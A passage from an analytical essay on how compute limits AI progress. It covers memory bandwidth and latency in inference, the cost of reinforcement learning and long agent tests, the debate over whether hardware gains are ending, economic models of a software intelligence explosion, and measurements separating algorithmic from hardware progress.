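Faster arithmetic, by contrast, lowers the threshold. In the simulations, the threshold was 2 × 10²⁸ for the H100 and 3 × 10²⁸ for its predecessor, the A100, because arithmetic speed had tripled between the two while network speed had only doubled.

### Memory and the speed of a single sequence

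When chips have too little memory for a training run, developers can make room by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, found that doing this throughout a model reduced peak memory use by about a quarter and slowed training by about a fifth. A shortage of memory can therefore lengthen a run even when the chips calculate quickly.

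When a language model generates text, memory bandwidth usually limits its speed more than processing speed does. The model produces one token at a time, each depending on all the earlier ones, and a dense model has to read all its weights for each new token. Suppose the weights occupy 1 terabyte and the model runs on a server with eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips. Each chip reads 8 terabytes per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, so the server reads 64 terabytes per second. One pass over the weights takes 1/64 of a second, so a single sequence can grow by at most 64 tokens per second. A test that requires the model to generate a million tokens one after another takes at least 15,625 seconds, or about 4 hours and 20 minutes.

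Running more copies of the test does not shorten it. The server can use each pass over the weights for hundreds of sequences at once, so its total output rises greatly, but no single sequence finishes earlier. Faster arithmetic would not help either. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* describes a similar example, a 1.6-terabyte model on twenty H100s. Reading the weights takes 27 milliseconds per token and the arithmetic takes 0.05 milliseconds, so for a single sequence the arithmetic units are idle more than 99 percent of the time.

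Comparing NVIDIA's H100 and H200 comes close to isolating the effect of memory, because the chips have the same processor but the H200 has more and faster memory. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* reports that the H200 produces up to 1.9 times the output of the H100 on a model with 70 billion weights. Its memory bandwidth is only 1.4 times as high, so part of the gain probably comes from the extra capacity, which lets the chip serve more sequences at once.

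Splitting one copy of the model over more chips speeds up a sequence because each chip reads only its share of the weights. Seventy-two B200s could in principle generate 576 tokens per second, nine times as many as eight B200s. At about that speed, latency becomes the limit. If each token requires 200 multiplications in sequence, and each multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds, the model cannot exceed about 560 tokens per second, however much bandwidth it has. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) combines these constraints in a model of the trade-off operators face between the speed of a sequence and the cost of each token.

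Sparse models ease the bandwidth limit considerably. In the most common design, called a mixture of experts, each layer contains many blocks of weights, or experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. Tao and colleagues give an example in which a layer has 128 experts and each token passes through four, about 3 percent of them. All the experts still take up memory, but for a single sequence the chips read only the chosen ones. The advantage shrinks when many sequences share a server, because together they use most of the experts.

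Other techniques reduce the amount of data read per token. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 8 halves it. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next several tokens and the large model checks them together in one pass, so a run of correct predictions requires only one reading of the large model's weights.

SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* report that, with these methods, a single B200 server generates up to 500 tokens per second for one user of GLM-5, a sparse model with 744 billion weights. At one byte per weight, reading the whole model for every token would have limited the server to 86 tokens per second. A million tokens takes 33 minutes at the higher speed and more than three hours at the lower one. Further gains of this kind will be harder, because latency accounts for most of the delay once a token takes less than about a millisecond. According to SemiAnalysis,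 memory bandwidth has risen two- to threefold with each generation of chips, while memory latency has not improved.

### Long tasks and reinforcement learning

Ordinary training avoids the token-by-token limit because the text already exists, so the chips can process all the tokens of a batch together. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The model has to write each attempt one token at a time before it can be scored.

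An attempt of 100,000 tokens takes 26 minutes at 64 tokens per second. About 5,000 rounds of attempting and learning then fit into three months, compared with 39,000 at 500 tokens per second. Vladimir Nesov, a commentator on AI hardware, points out that slow attempts lead to larger batches and fewer training steps in the available time. More chips allow more attempts per round, but the extra attempts eventually add little. Developers can keep the chips busy by starting new attempts before the slowest ones have finished, but the model then learns partly from attempts made with outdated weights.

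Testing whether an agent (a model that works through a task with tools, over many steps) can complete a long project means letting it work on the project. Many copies can attempt different projects at once, but the first full result arrives only when one of them finishes. The agent also has to wait whenever it compiles code or runs a program, and faster AI chips don't shorten those waits. Since AGI would have to handle work that takes people weeks, tests of the abilities that matter most will tend to be long.

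Developers can avoid some of this by testing parts of a project separately or by starting from a saved point. These methods work less well for failures that build up gradually over a long task.

### Are gains from AI hardware running out?

Faster hardware has so far eased most of these limits. Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025) that this trend is nearly over. As transistors shrink, arithmetic becomes more efficient, but moving data does not improve as quickly, and memory already fills most of a chip's area. He thinks a chip capable of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would be easy to build but impossible to keep supplied with data.

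According to Dettmers, GPUs reached their best performance per dollar around 2018. Later gains came from features that manufacturers could add only once, such as special units for matrix multiplication, high-bandwidth memory and number formats of 16, then 8, then 4 bits. He expects the drawbacks of further changes in number format to roughly cancel out the benefits. Better design of whole racks and data centres still helps, but he thinks those gains will end in 2026 or 2027.

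His conclusion about AGI depends on a further assumption, that steady improvement in AI takes exponentially growing resources. As long as chips improved exponentially, developers could supply those resources at a roughly steady cost. Without such improvement, he expects scaling to continue for only one or two more years. He also sets a higher bar for AGI than most of the people he criticises, because he requires it to do physical work. Part of his case is that data for training robots is too expensive.

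A blogger named Brian made an earlier version of the argument prematurely. When GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model, he wrote that the easy gains from low-level chip software were gone and that AI progress was slowing or about to slow.

Dan Fu replied to Dettmers a week later in *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Fu teaches at the University of California, San Diego, and leads the low-level chip software team at Together AI, which sells computing on AI chips and so has an interest in the outcome. According to the summary in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he argued that leading training runs, such as those of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, used only about 20 percent of their chips' peak arithmetic speed, and that inference often uses less than 10 percent. He added that existing models were trained on older hardware, so they did not yet show the effect of large clusters of the newest chips. The two men repeated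 these positions in January 2026 in a debate on The MAD Podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026).

Fu's figure for training is accurate. In the Llama 4 announcement that Nesov quotes, Meta reported 390 trillion operations per second per chip for the largest version, using 8-bit numbers on 32,000 GPUs. The H100's 8-bit peak is about 2,000 trillion, so utilisation was just under 20 percent. In October 2026, Tao and colleagues, from the same institute as Dettmers, reported 858 trillion per chip for a sparse model with 1.2 trillion weights, using 512 NVIDIA B300 chips. The B300's 8-bit peak is about 4,500 trillion, so utilisation was 19 percent even after they had redesigned their training software for such models.

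It is less clear how much this helps Fu's case. Meta's 390 trillion operations per second is 39 percent of the H100's 16-bit peak, about the same utilisation as in the 29-day example. The 8-bit figure of about 20 percent looks low partly because the 8-bit format doubled the peak without doubling the work done, which fits Dettmers's complaint that memory cannot supply data fast enough for the added arithmetic. Even perfect utilisation would make training only five times faster, and training compute has been growing fivefold every year. Much of the idle arithmetic capacity in inference is also due to waiting for weights to arrive from memory. Operators can use that capacity to serve more sequences at once, but it does little to speed up a single sequence.

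Chips have kept improving. The Rubin has 4 times the H100's 16-bit arithmetic speed, 5.7 times its memory bandwidth and 3.6 times its memory. Bandwidth has therefore grown faster than 16-bit arithmetic speed, contrary to what one would expect from Dettmers's argument. However, the Rubin package contains two pieces of silicon and the H100 only one, so arithmetic speed per piece has only about doubled. The B300s did 2.2 times as much useful work per chip as Meta's GPUs, but each B300 also has two pieces of silicon, so the gain per piece was about 10 percent, although the two runs differed too much for a precise comparison.

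The evidence of progress is better for whole systems. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The index behind the first figure also counts memory and the links between chips. Each unit of arithmetic capacity in the newer stock of hardware therefore supports about 1.8 times as much agent work as before. Dettmers expected this kind of gain to last until 2026 or 2027, so it does not yet contradict his prediction.

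Dettmers has good reason to say that better chips alone cannot sustain the growth of AI computing. Hennessy (2026) similarly argues in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* that demand for computation grows fourfold a year, about twice the rate at which GPUs improve. The rest has to come from buying more chips. But even if chips stopped improving altogether, AGI might still be possible. Dettmers gives little weight to better algorithms, though Epoch AI found that algorithmic efficiency was tripling each year.

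### Which limits money can remove

A company with more money can buy more memory and run more tests at the same time, if enough chips are available. It can also shorten a training run, but with diminishing returns. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that when communication limits a run, utilisation falls roughly with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. If it falls with the cube root, eight times as many chips do four times the work. When latency limits a run, adding chips doesn't shorten it.

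An operator can also speed up a single sequence, up to a point, by spending more to split the model over more chips, serve fewer users on each, or buy specialised chips that keep the weights in small, fast memory beside the arithmetic units. All of these raise the cost per token, which a laboratory may accept for an important test even if ordinary customers would not.

Other limits can be eased only through research, and a larger chip budget does not guarantee that the research will succeed. Making effective use of larger batches or of models with fewer layers would require better training methods. Shorter delays would require new chips and networks. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt that anything like present technology could cut these delays more than tenfold, because a tenfold cut would already leave them only several times as long as a single memory access. Distance adds a delay that no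 design can remove, because light in optical fibre travels only about 200 metres in a microsecond.

Training runs of present size are still far from these harder limits, since the 29-day run could in principle finish in hours. Long tests of agents are much closer to them. SemiAnalysis reports 500 tokens per second, already near the 560 that a 9-microsecond delay would allow. Going much faster would require shorter delays or a way to produce several tokens per pass.

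## Economic models of AI research

Economists study how much AI research slows when researchers cannot run more experiments, using models in which research has two inputs, thinking and computing power. They ask what would happen if AI systems made thinking abundant while the stock of chips stayed the same. Progress would speed up at first. Whether it would keep accelerating depends on how fast new ideas get harder to find and on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments.

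### Ideas that get harder to find

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) starts with an example that leaves out experiments. One AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same chips can run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two systems need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four systems need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the number of systems keeps doubling.

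If the second doubling takes only three papers, however, two systems finish it in a month and a half. If that pattern continues, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and all of them together take eight months. The pattern must eventually break down because software cannot become infinitely efficient, but software could improve a great deal before then.

Progress accelerates if each doubling of software takes less than twice as much research as the last, and slows if it takes more. Eth and Davidson express this as *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles, so progress accelerates when *r* is above 1. Historical estimates of *r* include 1.4 for image recognition, 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Their best guess for AI software as a whole was 1 to 4, but they lowered it to between 0.5 and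 2 for fixed hardware because faster computers may account for some of the past progress. Since that range includes values above and below 1, it remains unclear whether progress would accelerate without better hardware.

A value of *r* below 1 would still allow fast progress for a while. If *r* were 0.7 and the first doubling took a month, each doubling would take 35 percent longer than the one before, and software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

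### A formula with two inputs

Lowering *r* by judgement is a crude way to allow for fixed hardware. The alternative is to make compute an input in its own right. Tom Davidson does this in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using a standard formula called the constant-elasticity production function:

*Y* = [*αK*^*ρ* + (1 − *α*)*L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

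Here *Y* is the speed of software progress, *K* is compute and *L* is the amount of cognitive labour. All three equal 1 today, so *Y* = 3 means progress at three times the present speed. The weight *α* measures how much compute matters at present. The parameter *ρ* determines the elasticity of substitution, *σ* = 1/(1 − *ρ*), so the inputs are complements if *ρ* is negative and substitutes if it lies between 0 and 1. As *ρ* approaches 0, *σ* approaches 1 and the formula approaches the Cobb-Douglas function, *K*^*α* × *L*^(1 − *α*).

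If compute stays at 1 while labour grows without limit, and *ρ* is negative, *L*^*ρ* shrinks towards zero and *Y* approaches *α*^(1/*ρ*). With equal weights (*α* = 0.5), this limit is 2^(−1/*ρ*). For *ρ* = −0.2, it is 2⁵, or 32. In that case, no number of AI researchers, however clever or fast, could make progress more than 32 times as fast as today.

Much of the loss occurs well before the ceiling. At *ρ* = −0.4, ten times the labour contributes 10^−0.4, or about 0.40. The average of that and the 1 contributed by compute is 0.70, and 0.70^−2.5 is about 2.4. Ten times the thought therefore yields only 2.4 times the progress. The same calculation for other values, again with equal weights, gives these speeds:

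| *ρ* | *σ* | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The value of *α* has a large effect on the ceiling, although Davidson, who assumes equal weights, considers it less important than *ρ*. Cunningham and colleagues show that when a company spends its research budget efficiently, the current importance of each input equals its share of spending. They also cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training AI models. If compute made up the other two thirds, the ceiling would fall from 32 to 7.6 at *ρ* = −0.2, and from 5.7 to 2.8 at *ρ* = −0.4.

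### Epoch AI's objection

Epoch AI used this reasoning to argue against a software intelligence explosion, in a passage that Davidson quotes. If experiments and insight are complements, AI systems can accelerate software progress only until compute becomes the bottleneck. How soon that happens depends on the elasticity of substitution in AI research. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate for this, so it used one that the economists Oberfield and Raval had made in 2014 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Their estimate of 0.7 corresponds to a *ρ* of about −0.4, which Epoch AI judged low enough to end the acceleration before software became even ten times as efficient.

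Davidson could not tell how Epoch AI had arrived at the factor of ten. The formula limits how fast software can improve but does not by itself limit how far. At the ceiling of 5.7 times today's pace, a year's worth of progress would take about nine weeks. Progress would eventually slow from a peak no higher than this, because ideas get harder to find and extra labour could no longer raise the speed to compensate.

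Other estimates for the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15. With equal weights, these give ceilings between about 2 and 100. The objection is therefore strong if AI research resembles an average industry. Davidson mostly replies with reasons why it might not.

### How well the replies hold up

Economists usually estimate *ρ* from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two. Davidson points out that automated research could raise this ratio by several orders of magnitude, and that nobody has tested the formula over such a range. This is a good reason to distrust these estimates for AI research, but it does not show whether they are too low or too high.

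Davidson infers the direction of the error from the finding that estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to zero. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is because firms cannot make good use of a sudden influx of workers at first, but later invent production methods that can. Davidson thinks that fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. The comparison is imperfect, because firms that reorganise over decades can also buy new equipment, and learning how to do research with few experiments may require experiments.

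The economic estimates also describe the effect of adding workers, whereas AI systems doing research would become smarter and faster as well. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every employee were as good as the best one, rather than the median one. Their median answer was six times. If that is right, better researchers could speed up progress by more than the 5.7-fold limit implied by the manufacturing estimate, with no additional compute. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but the mechanism is plausible because a better researcher chooses more informative experiments, which has the same effect as having more compute. An assembly worker has less scope to get several times as much output from a machine.

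Another reply is that the objection wrongly assumes that fixed compute means a fixed number of experiments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can train twice as many models of a given ability on the same chips. A sceptic can answer that the only experiments that matter are near-frontier ones, which are close in size to the largest training runs. Better algorithms do not increase the number of these experiments, because companies use the gains to improve their largest models, and the experiments have to keep pace with those models.

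Davidson has two responses. First, researchers may be able to draw conclusions from smaller and smaller tests. Second, if the sceptic were right, algorithmic progress should already have slowed, and it did not. Over the previous ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run kept falling, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence against the view that such experiments are indispensable. It is weaker evidence against milder forms of the bottleneck, since the number of researchers was rising at the same time and may have made up for the missing experiments.

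It is harder to judge how far small tests can replace large ones. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But OpenAI was predicting how a known method would perform at a larger size. Researchers looking for new methods have to know which of several candidates will perform best at that size, and tests on small models may rank them differently.

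Davidson's remaining argument about experiments is that AI can improve in several ways, and only one of them has to avoid the bottleneck. Developers can write better prompts, adjust a finished model with a little extra training, or build software that lets it use tools and work in steps. None of these methods requires a large training run. However, Davidson and Thomas Houlden concede in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) that such improvements may have strongly diminishing returns if the underlying model stays the same.

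Finally, Davidson considers it implausible that an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that the ceiling would be below thirtyfold. Such researchers could debug experiments before running them, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the software. He therefore puts *ρ* between −0.2 and 0, but acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a lower ceiling. The range also depends on giving compute and labour equal weights. If compute has a weight of two thirds, a thirtyfold ceiling requires a *ρ* of −0.12 instead of −0.2.

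Davidson adds that the exact value of *ρ* within his range hardly matters until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. The table above suggests it matters sooner. With a thousand times the labour, progress is 32 times as fast at *ρ* = 0 but only 10 times as fast at *ρ* = −0.2.

Together, the replies make the manufacturing figure a weak guide to AI research, but they do not establish a better one. Davidson cautiously estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that a software intelligence explosion happens despite compute bottlenecks. He defines the explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in less than a year without additional hardware, so a thousandfold gain in a year would not count. His estimate is not the probability that compute is no bottleneck, or a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

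If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as Epoch AI found, a 100,000-fold gain takes about ten and a half years. Achieving it in one year requires an average of more than ten times that pace. This is impossible with the manufacturing figure and equal weights, so the estimate depends on rejecting that figure.

### Evidence from four AI companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill of MIT and Cheryl Wu of Yale tried to measure the elasticity in AI research directly. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 firm-years, each describing one company in one year.

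Their method uses prices. Suppose wages rise relative to the price of compute. A company that can easily replace people's thinking with computation will buy much more compute per employee, while a company that cannot will keep roughly the same mix. If companies minimise their costs, the relationship is

ln(*K*/*H*) = *σ* ln(*w*/*p*) + constant,

where *K* is research compute, *H* is the number of employees, *w* is the wage and *p* is the price of compute. The slope of the line through the data is the elasticity of substitution. Whitfill and Wu allowed each company its own constant and estimated a slope of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. By this measure, thought and compute are good substitutes.

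They then tried a version in which the scarce input is the number of near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. They divided research compute by training compute and multiplied the result by a factor for how well smaller tests predict large runs. This adds the term (1 − *σ*) ln *T* to the equation, where *T* is training compute. The estimate of *σ* fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. Negative values are impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If *σ* is zero, extra thought without extra experiments would produce no additional progress.

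Both versions describe the same history, in which compute became much cheaper relative to wages and companies used far more of it per employee. If raw compute is the relevant input, companies shifted towards the input that was getting cheaper, as buyers do when two goods are substitutes. But the largest training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell, so the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. When buyers spend a larger share of their budgets on something as its price rises, they usually have no good replacement for it.

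It is unclear which version is right. Whitfill and Wu note that if raw compute were the correct measure, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely. This favours the version with near-frontier experiments, although that version relies more on the poorest data in the study.

The companies did not publish how much compute they used for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. If the true fraction were different but constant, the elasticities would stay the same, because only the constant in the equation would change. If the fraction changed over the decade, both elasticity estimates could be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that gives some reason to doubt the one-third figure. It found that 90 percent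 of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs. That would make research compute nine times training compute, though the two sources may define the categories differently.

The assumption weakens the second estimate most. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run never changes, so the data cannot show how companies trade experiments against labour. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, which leaves only the number of employees for prices to explain. In effect, the regression shows that companies with a given amount of training compute did not employ fewer people when labour was relatively expensive. Rapidly growing start-ups may hire at the same rate for many reasons unrelated to experiments.

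Both estimates have other weaknesses. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Companies may also have bought more compute because investors gave them more money or because larger models worked better, rather than because compute had become cheaper. Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with fewer years, with DeepMind alone and with different ways of calculating prices. The second estimate was always near or below zero. The first was usually well above 1, but one alternative calculation of compute prices produced 0.89, which would make thought and compute complements in that case too.

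### When growth becomes explosive

Whitfill and Wu also worked out what their elasticity implies for a software intelligence explosion. In their model, algorithms improve at a rate proportional to *A*^*φ* × *F*^*λ*. *A* is the present quality of algorithms, and *F* is research effort, which combines compute and labour in a constant-elasticity function. If *φ* is below 1, each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last. The exponent *λ* is at most 1 and reflects duplicated work when many researchers work in parallel. Better algorithms allow the same chips to run more AI researchers, which increases labour. The condition for explosive growth depends on *σ*:

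| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for explosive growth | With *φ* = 0.75, *λ* = 0.6 and equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | *φ* > 1 | 0.75, not met |
| Exactly 1 | *φ* + (1 − *α*)*λ* > 1 | 1.05, barely met |
| Above 1 | *φ* + *λ* > 1 | 1.35, met |

If *σ* is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort, and adding AI researchers eventually makes no difference. Algorithms could then improve explosively only if each discovery made the next one so much easier that a constant number of human researchers would also produce an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible. If *σ* is above 1, they think an explosion is at least possible.

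The numbers in the last column are median values from Forethought's simulation of a software intelligence explosion. Davidson and Houlden assumed an elasticity of 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, in which more thought can speed up progress without limit. They imagined AI systems that replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable ones, each thinking 30 times as fast. After a deduction for duplicated work, this is equivalent to about 230 times the labour, and with equal weights it makes progress 15 times as fast. With the same labour but a *ρ* of −0.4, the speedup would be about 4. They also considered surveys and other evidence, and used a median speedup of 8.

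They estimated *r* separately, starting from the value of 1.4 for image recognition. They raised it to about 4, mainly because better software makes AI systems more capable as well as cheaper. They then lowered it to 3 because experiment compute would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer find the easy improvements that larger machines make available, and to 1.2 to account for ideas that people will have used up by 2030. The first two reductions, both for fixed hardware, account for most of the fall from 4, and both are rough guesses. If they were moderately larger, *r* would be below 1 and progress would slow after the initial jump.

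When all these values were varied over wide ranges, 57 percent of the simulations produced at least three years of AI progress in one year, and 18 percent produced at least ten. A year of progress here means about a tenfold increase in effective compute, the recent annual gain from better software and growing compute combined. Davidson's threshold of a 100,000-fold increase therefore corresponds to five years of progress, and his estimate of 10 to 40 percent is broadly consistent with the simulations. This agreement provides little evidence about the bottleneck, because the simulations assume an elasticity of 1.

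A negative *ρ* rules out growth that accelerates for ever, but it allows a large, temporary acceleration. At *ρ* = −0.2, progress could become many times faster before compute held it back. How far AI would advance in that time depends on all the model's other parameters.

### Training each new model

New methods help AI researchers only after developers build them into a model, and training a leading model takes weeks or months. If each generation requires such a training run, the cycle cannot be shorter than the run. This limit would apply even if companies had enough compute for all the experiments they wanted.

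Eth and Davidson answer that many improvements do not require training from scratch, and that developers can use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten the next run. For instance, if methods become 30 times as efficient, a run could take a third of the time and still produce a model with ten times the effective compute. Rapid progress would also give companies a stronger incentive than they have now to avoid long runs.

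Davidson and Houlden added retraining to their simulation by requiring training time to halve whenever the pace of software progress doubled. Each halving requires one extra doubling of software. In a typical accelerating case, the pace would double after every five doublings of software without retraining, and after every six with it. The overall results barely changed, with at least three years of progress occurring within one year in 57 percent of simulations with retraining and 56 percent without it.

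In the spreadsheet model from Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), retraining made a software intelligence explosion take about three times as long if training runs lasted 100 days at the start, and about twice as long if they lasted 30. Except under very extreme assumptions, the explosion then took more than ten months in the first case and more than seven in the second. These delays were longer than those in Forethought's theoretical analysis because that analysis assumes that training runs have already become short when the explosion begins.

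Forethought concludes that the need to retrain models would slow an intelligence explosion without preventing it. That is reasonable as long as developers can keep shortening training, and the physical minimum for a run of today's size is only hours. But the simulation sets no minimum duration for any step. Reinforcement learning on long tasks and tests of the finished model are harder to shorten than ordinary training, and they could limit how fast AI improves.

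### Newer models of self-improvement

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues proposed a way to tell whether progress is accelerating without knowing the production function. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI increases research effort, and more research produces better algorithms. If a one percent improvement in algorithms leads, by way of this loop, to a large enough increase in the rate of further improvement, the acceleration sustains itself. The condition is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

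- The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both roughly triple each year, so it is about 1.
- The response of capability to algorithmic efficiency is about 6.5, on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many tests of AI.
- The response of research effort to capability is the least certain. Given the other two values, it has to exceed 1/6.5, or 0.15.

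For the loop to sustain itself, one more point on the index would therefore have to make research at least 15 percent more productive. A point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, two successive versions of Anthropic's model. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speedup, which is probably too high, but even that works out to only 9 percent per point over the 16 points gained since February 2025. By this calculation, the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising.

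In this model, compute bottlenecks mean that if AI systems become more capable while experiment compute stays the same, each further gain in capability adds less to research. Progress could therefore pass the 15 percent threshold and later drop below it. In practice, compute would probably grow, because more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this second feedback loop can help sustain an acceleration that software alone could not.

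They also describe a bottleneck that would remain even if AI researchers needed no experiments. Many new methods may be useful only in large models. In an extreme case, capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of algorithms and *T* is training compute. Once *A* exceeds *T*, better algorithms don't increase capability unless training compute also grows. However, researchers may have found methods suited to large models because companies were building ever larger ones. With a fixed stock of chips, they might look for different methods.

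In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) divides AI research into many tasks that cannot easily replace one another. AI can speed up research by learning to do a larger share of these tasks or by doing more work per unit of compute on the tasks it already does. In this model, an intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks left to humans limit the pace of research, and if it only learns new tasks, the same chips have to cover more work.

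Tadepalli estimated the share of tasks from measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Since 2023, the length of tasks that the best models complete half the time had doubled about every 131 days. If long tasks become rarer in a regular pattern, each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work still left to humans, which is much faster than an explosion requires. Efficiency is the tighter constraint, because each doubling of total research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the factor of 2 needed to sustain the acceleration.

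Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, varying the inputs within plausible ranges, and an explosion occurred in 49 percent of them. He warns that this figure is not a probability, because it depends on the ranges he chose. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80 percent of the simulations, and uncertainty about how fast it improves mattered more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined.

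The only compute in his model is inference compute, which runs the AI researchers. He leaves out experiment compute, though he describes it as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. He therefore arrives at 49 percent by assuming that AI researchers never have to wait for an experiment. Adding experiments as another essential input would lower the figure, perhaps by a lot.

The dispute depends most on the elasticity between thought and experiments, which remains unknown. Cunningham and colleagues call the existing estimate inconclusive and suggest that AI companies measure the elasticity themselves. A company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. This would be expensive with human researchers but cheaper with AI systems. The cheapest method would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers,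 with twice the compute, and with both.

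## Measurements that separate algorithms from hardware

Nobody has a good estimate of how well thought can replace experiments, but researchers have measured how much of AI's progress so far came from better methods and how much from bigger machines. Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation had beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. In his account, researchers usually plan as if the available computing power were constant, in which case it makes sense to build in what people know about the problem. But over slightly more than the length of a typical project, far more computing power becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake the rest. He identified search and learning as those methods.

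His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In 1997 a program that relied on deep search beat Kasparov, which dismayed researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. In a 1970s speech recognition contest, statistical methods that used much more computation beat systems built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied the following week in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that the networks behind the success in vision have human knowledge built into their structure. Their designers made them treat an object the same way wherever it appears in an image, and a network that had to learn this would need many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the network's design and training procedure, and assemble and label the data. In Brooks's view, researchers still supplied as much ingenuity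 as before, but in different parts of the work. He added that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, was slowing, so researchers should not count on the extra computation.

Sutton's and Brooks's essays conflict less than they seem to. Sutton's examples show which kind of method works best when computation is plentiful, but somebody still has to design such a method, as Brooks's examples show. Neither essay measures how much of the improvement came from the method and how much from the hardware.

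### Counting a better method as extra compute

Researchers usually compare algorithms with hardware by measuring a method's compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for a given performance. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, had a gain of at least 23 on English-to-German translation when Google researchers introduced it in 2017. The best earlier system had taken 7.7 × 10¹⁹ operations to train, and a basic Transformer did slightly better after 3.3 × 10¹⁸.

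Hernandez and Brown (2020) applied this idea to image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, the AlexNet study on which Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress. They trained published designs from 2012 to 2019 on the same set of labelled photographs and counted the operations each one needed to match AlexNet, which meant having the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1 percent of the images. By 2019 the most efficient design, EfficientNet, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. It made 22 times fewer passes through the photographs and used half as many operations per pass. Moore's law would have made the same training about 11 times cheaper over those seven years.

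Small choices in training affect the measured gain. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if training had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed how the training software adjusted its step size, which often raised the measured efficiency of the newer designs two- to fourfold. The method only measures reductions in the computation needed to match AlexNet, so it omits abilities that AlexNet could not have reached with any amount of computation.

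### Fitting the record of language models

Retraining every important language model would cost too much, so Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the gain from published results. They collected the scores of 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text. The score they used is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. They then fitted a formula of this form:

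*L* = (*A*/*N*^*α*) × e^(−*at*) + (*B*/*D*^*β*) × e^(−*bt*)

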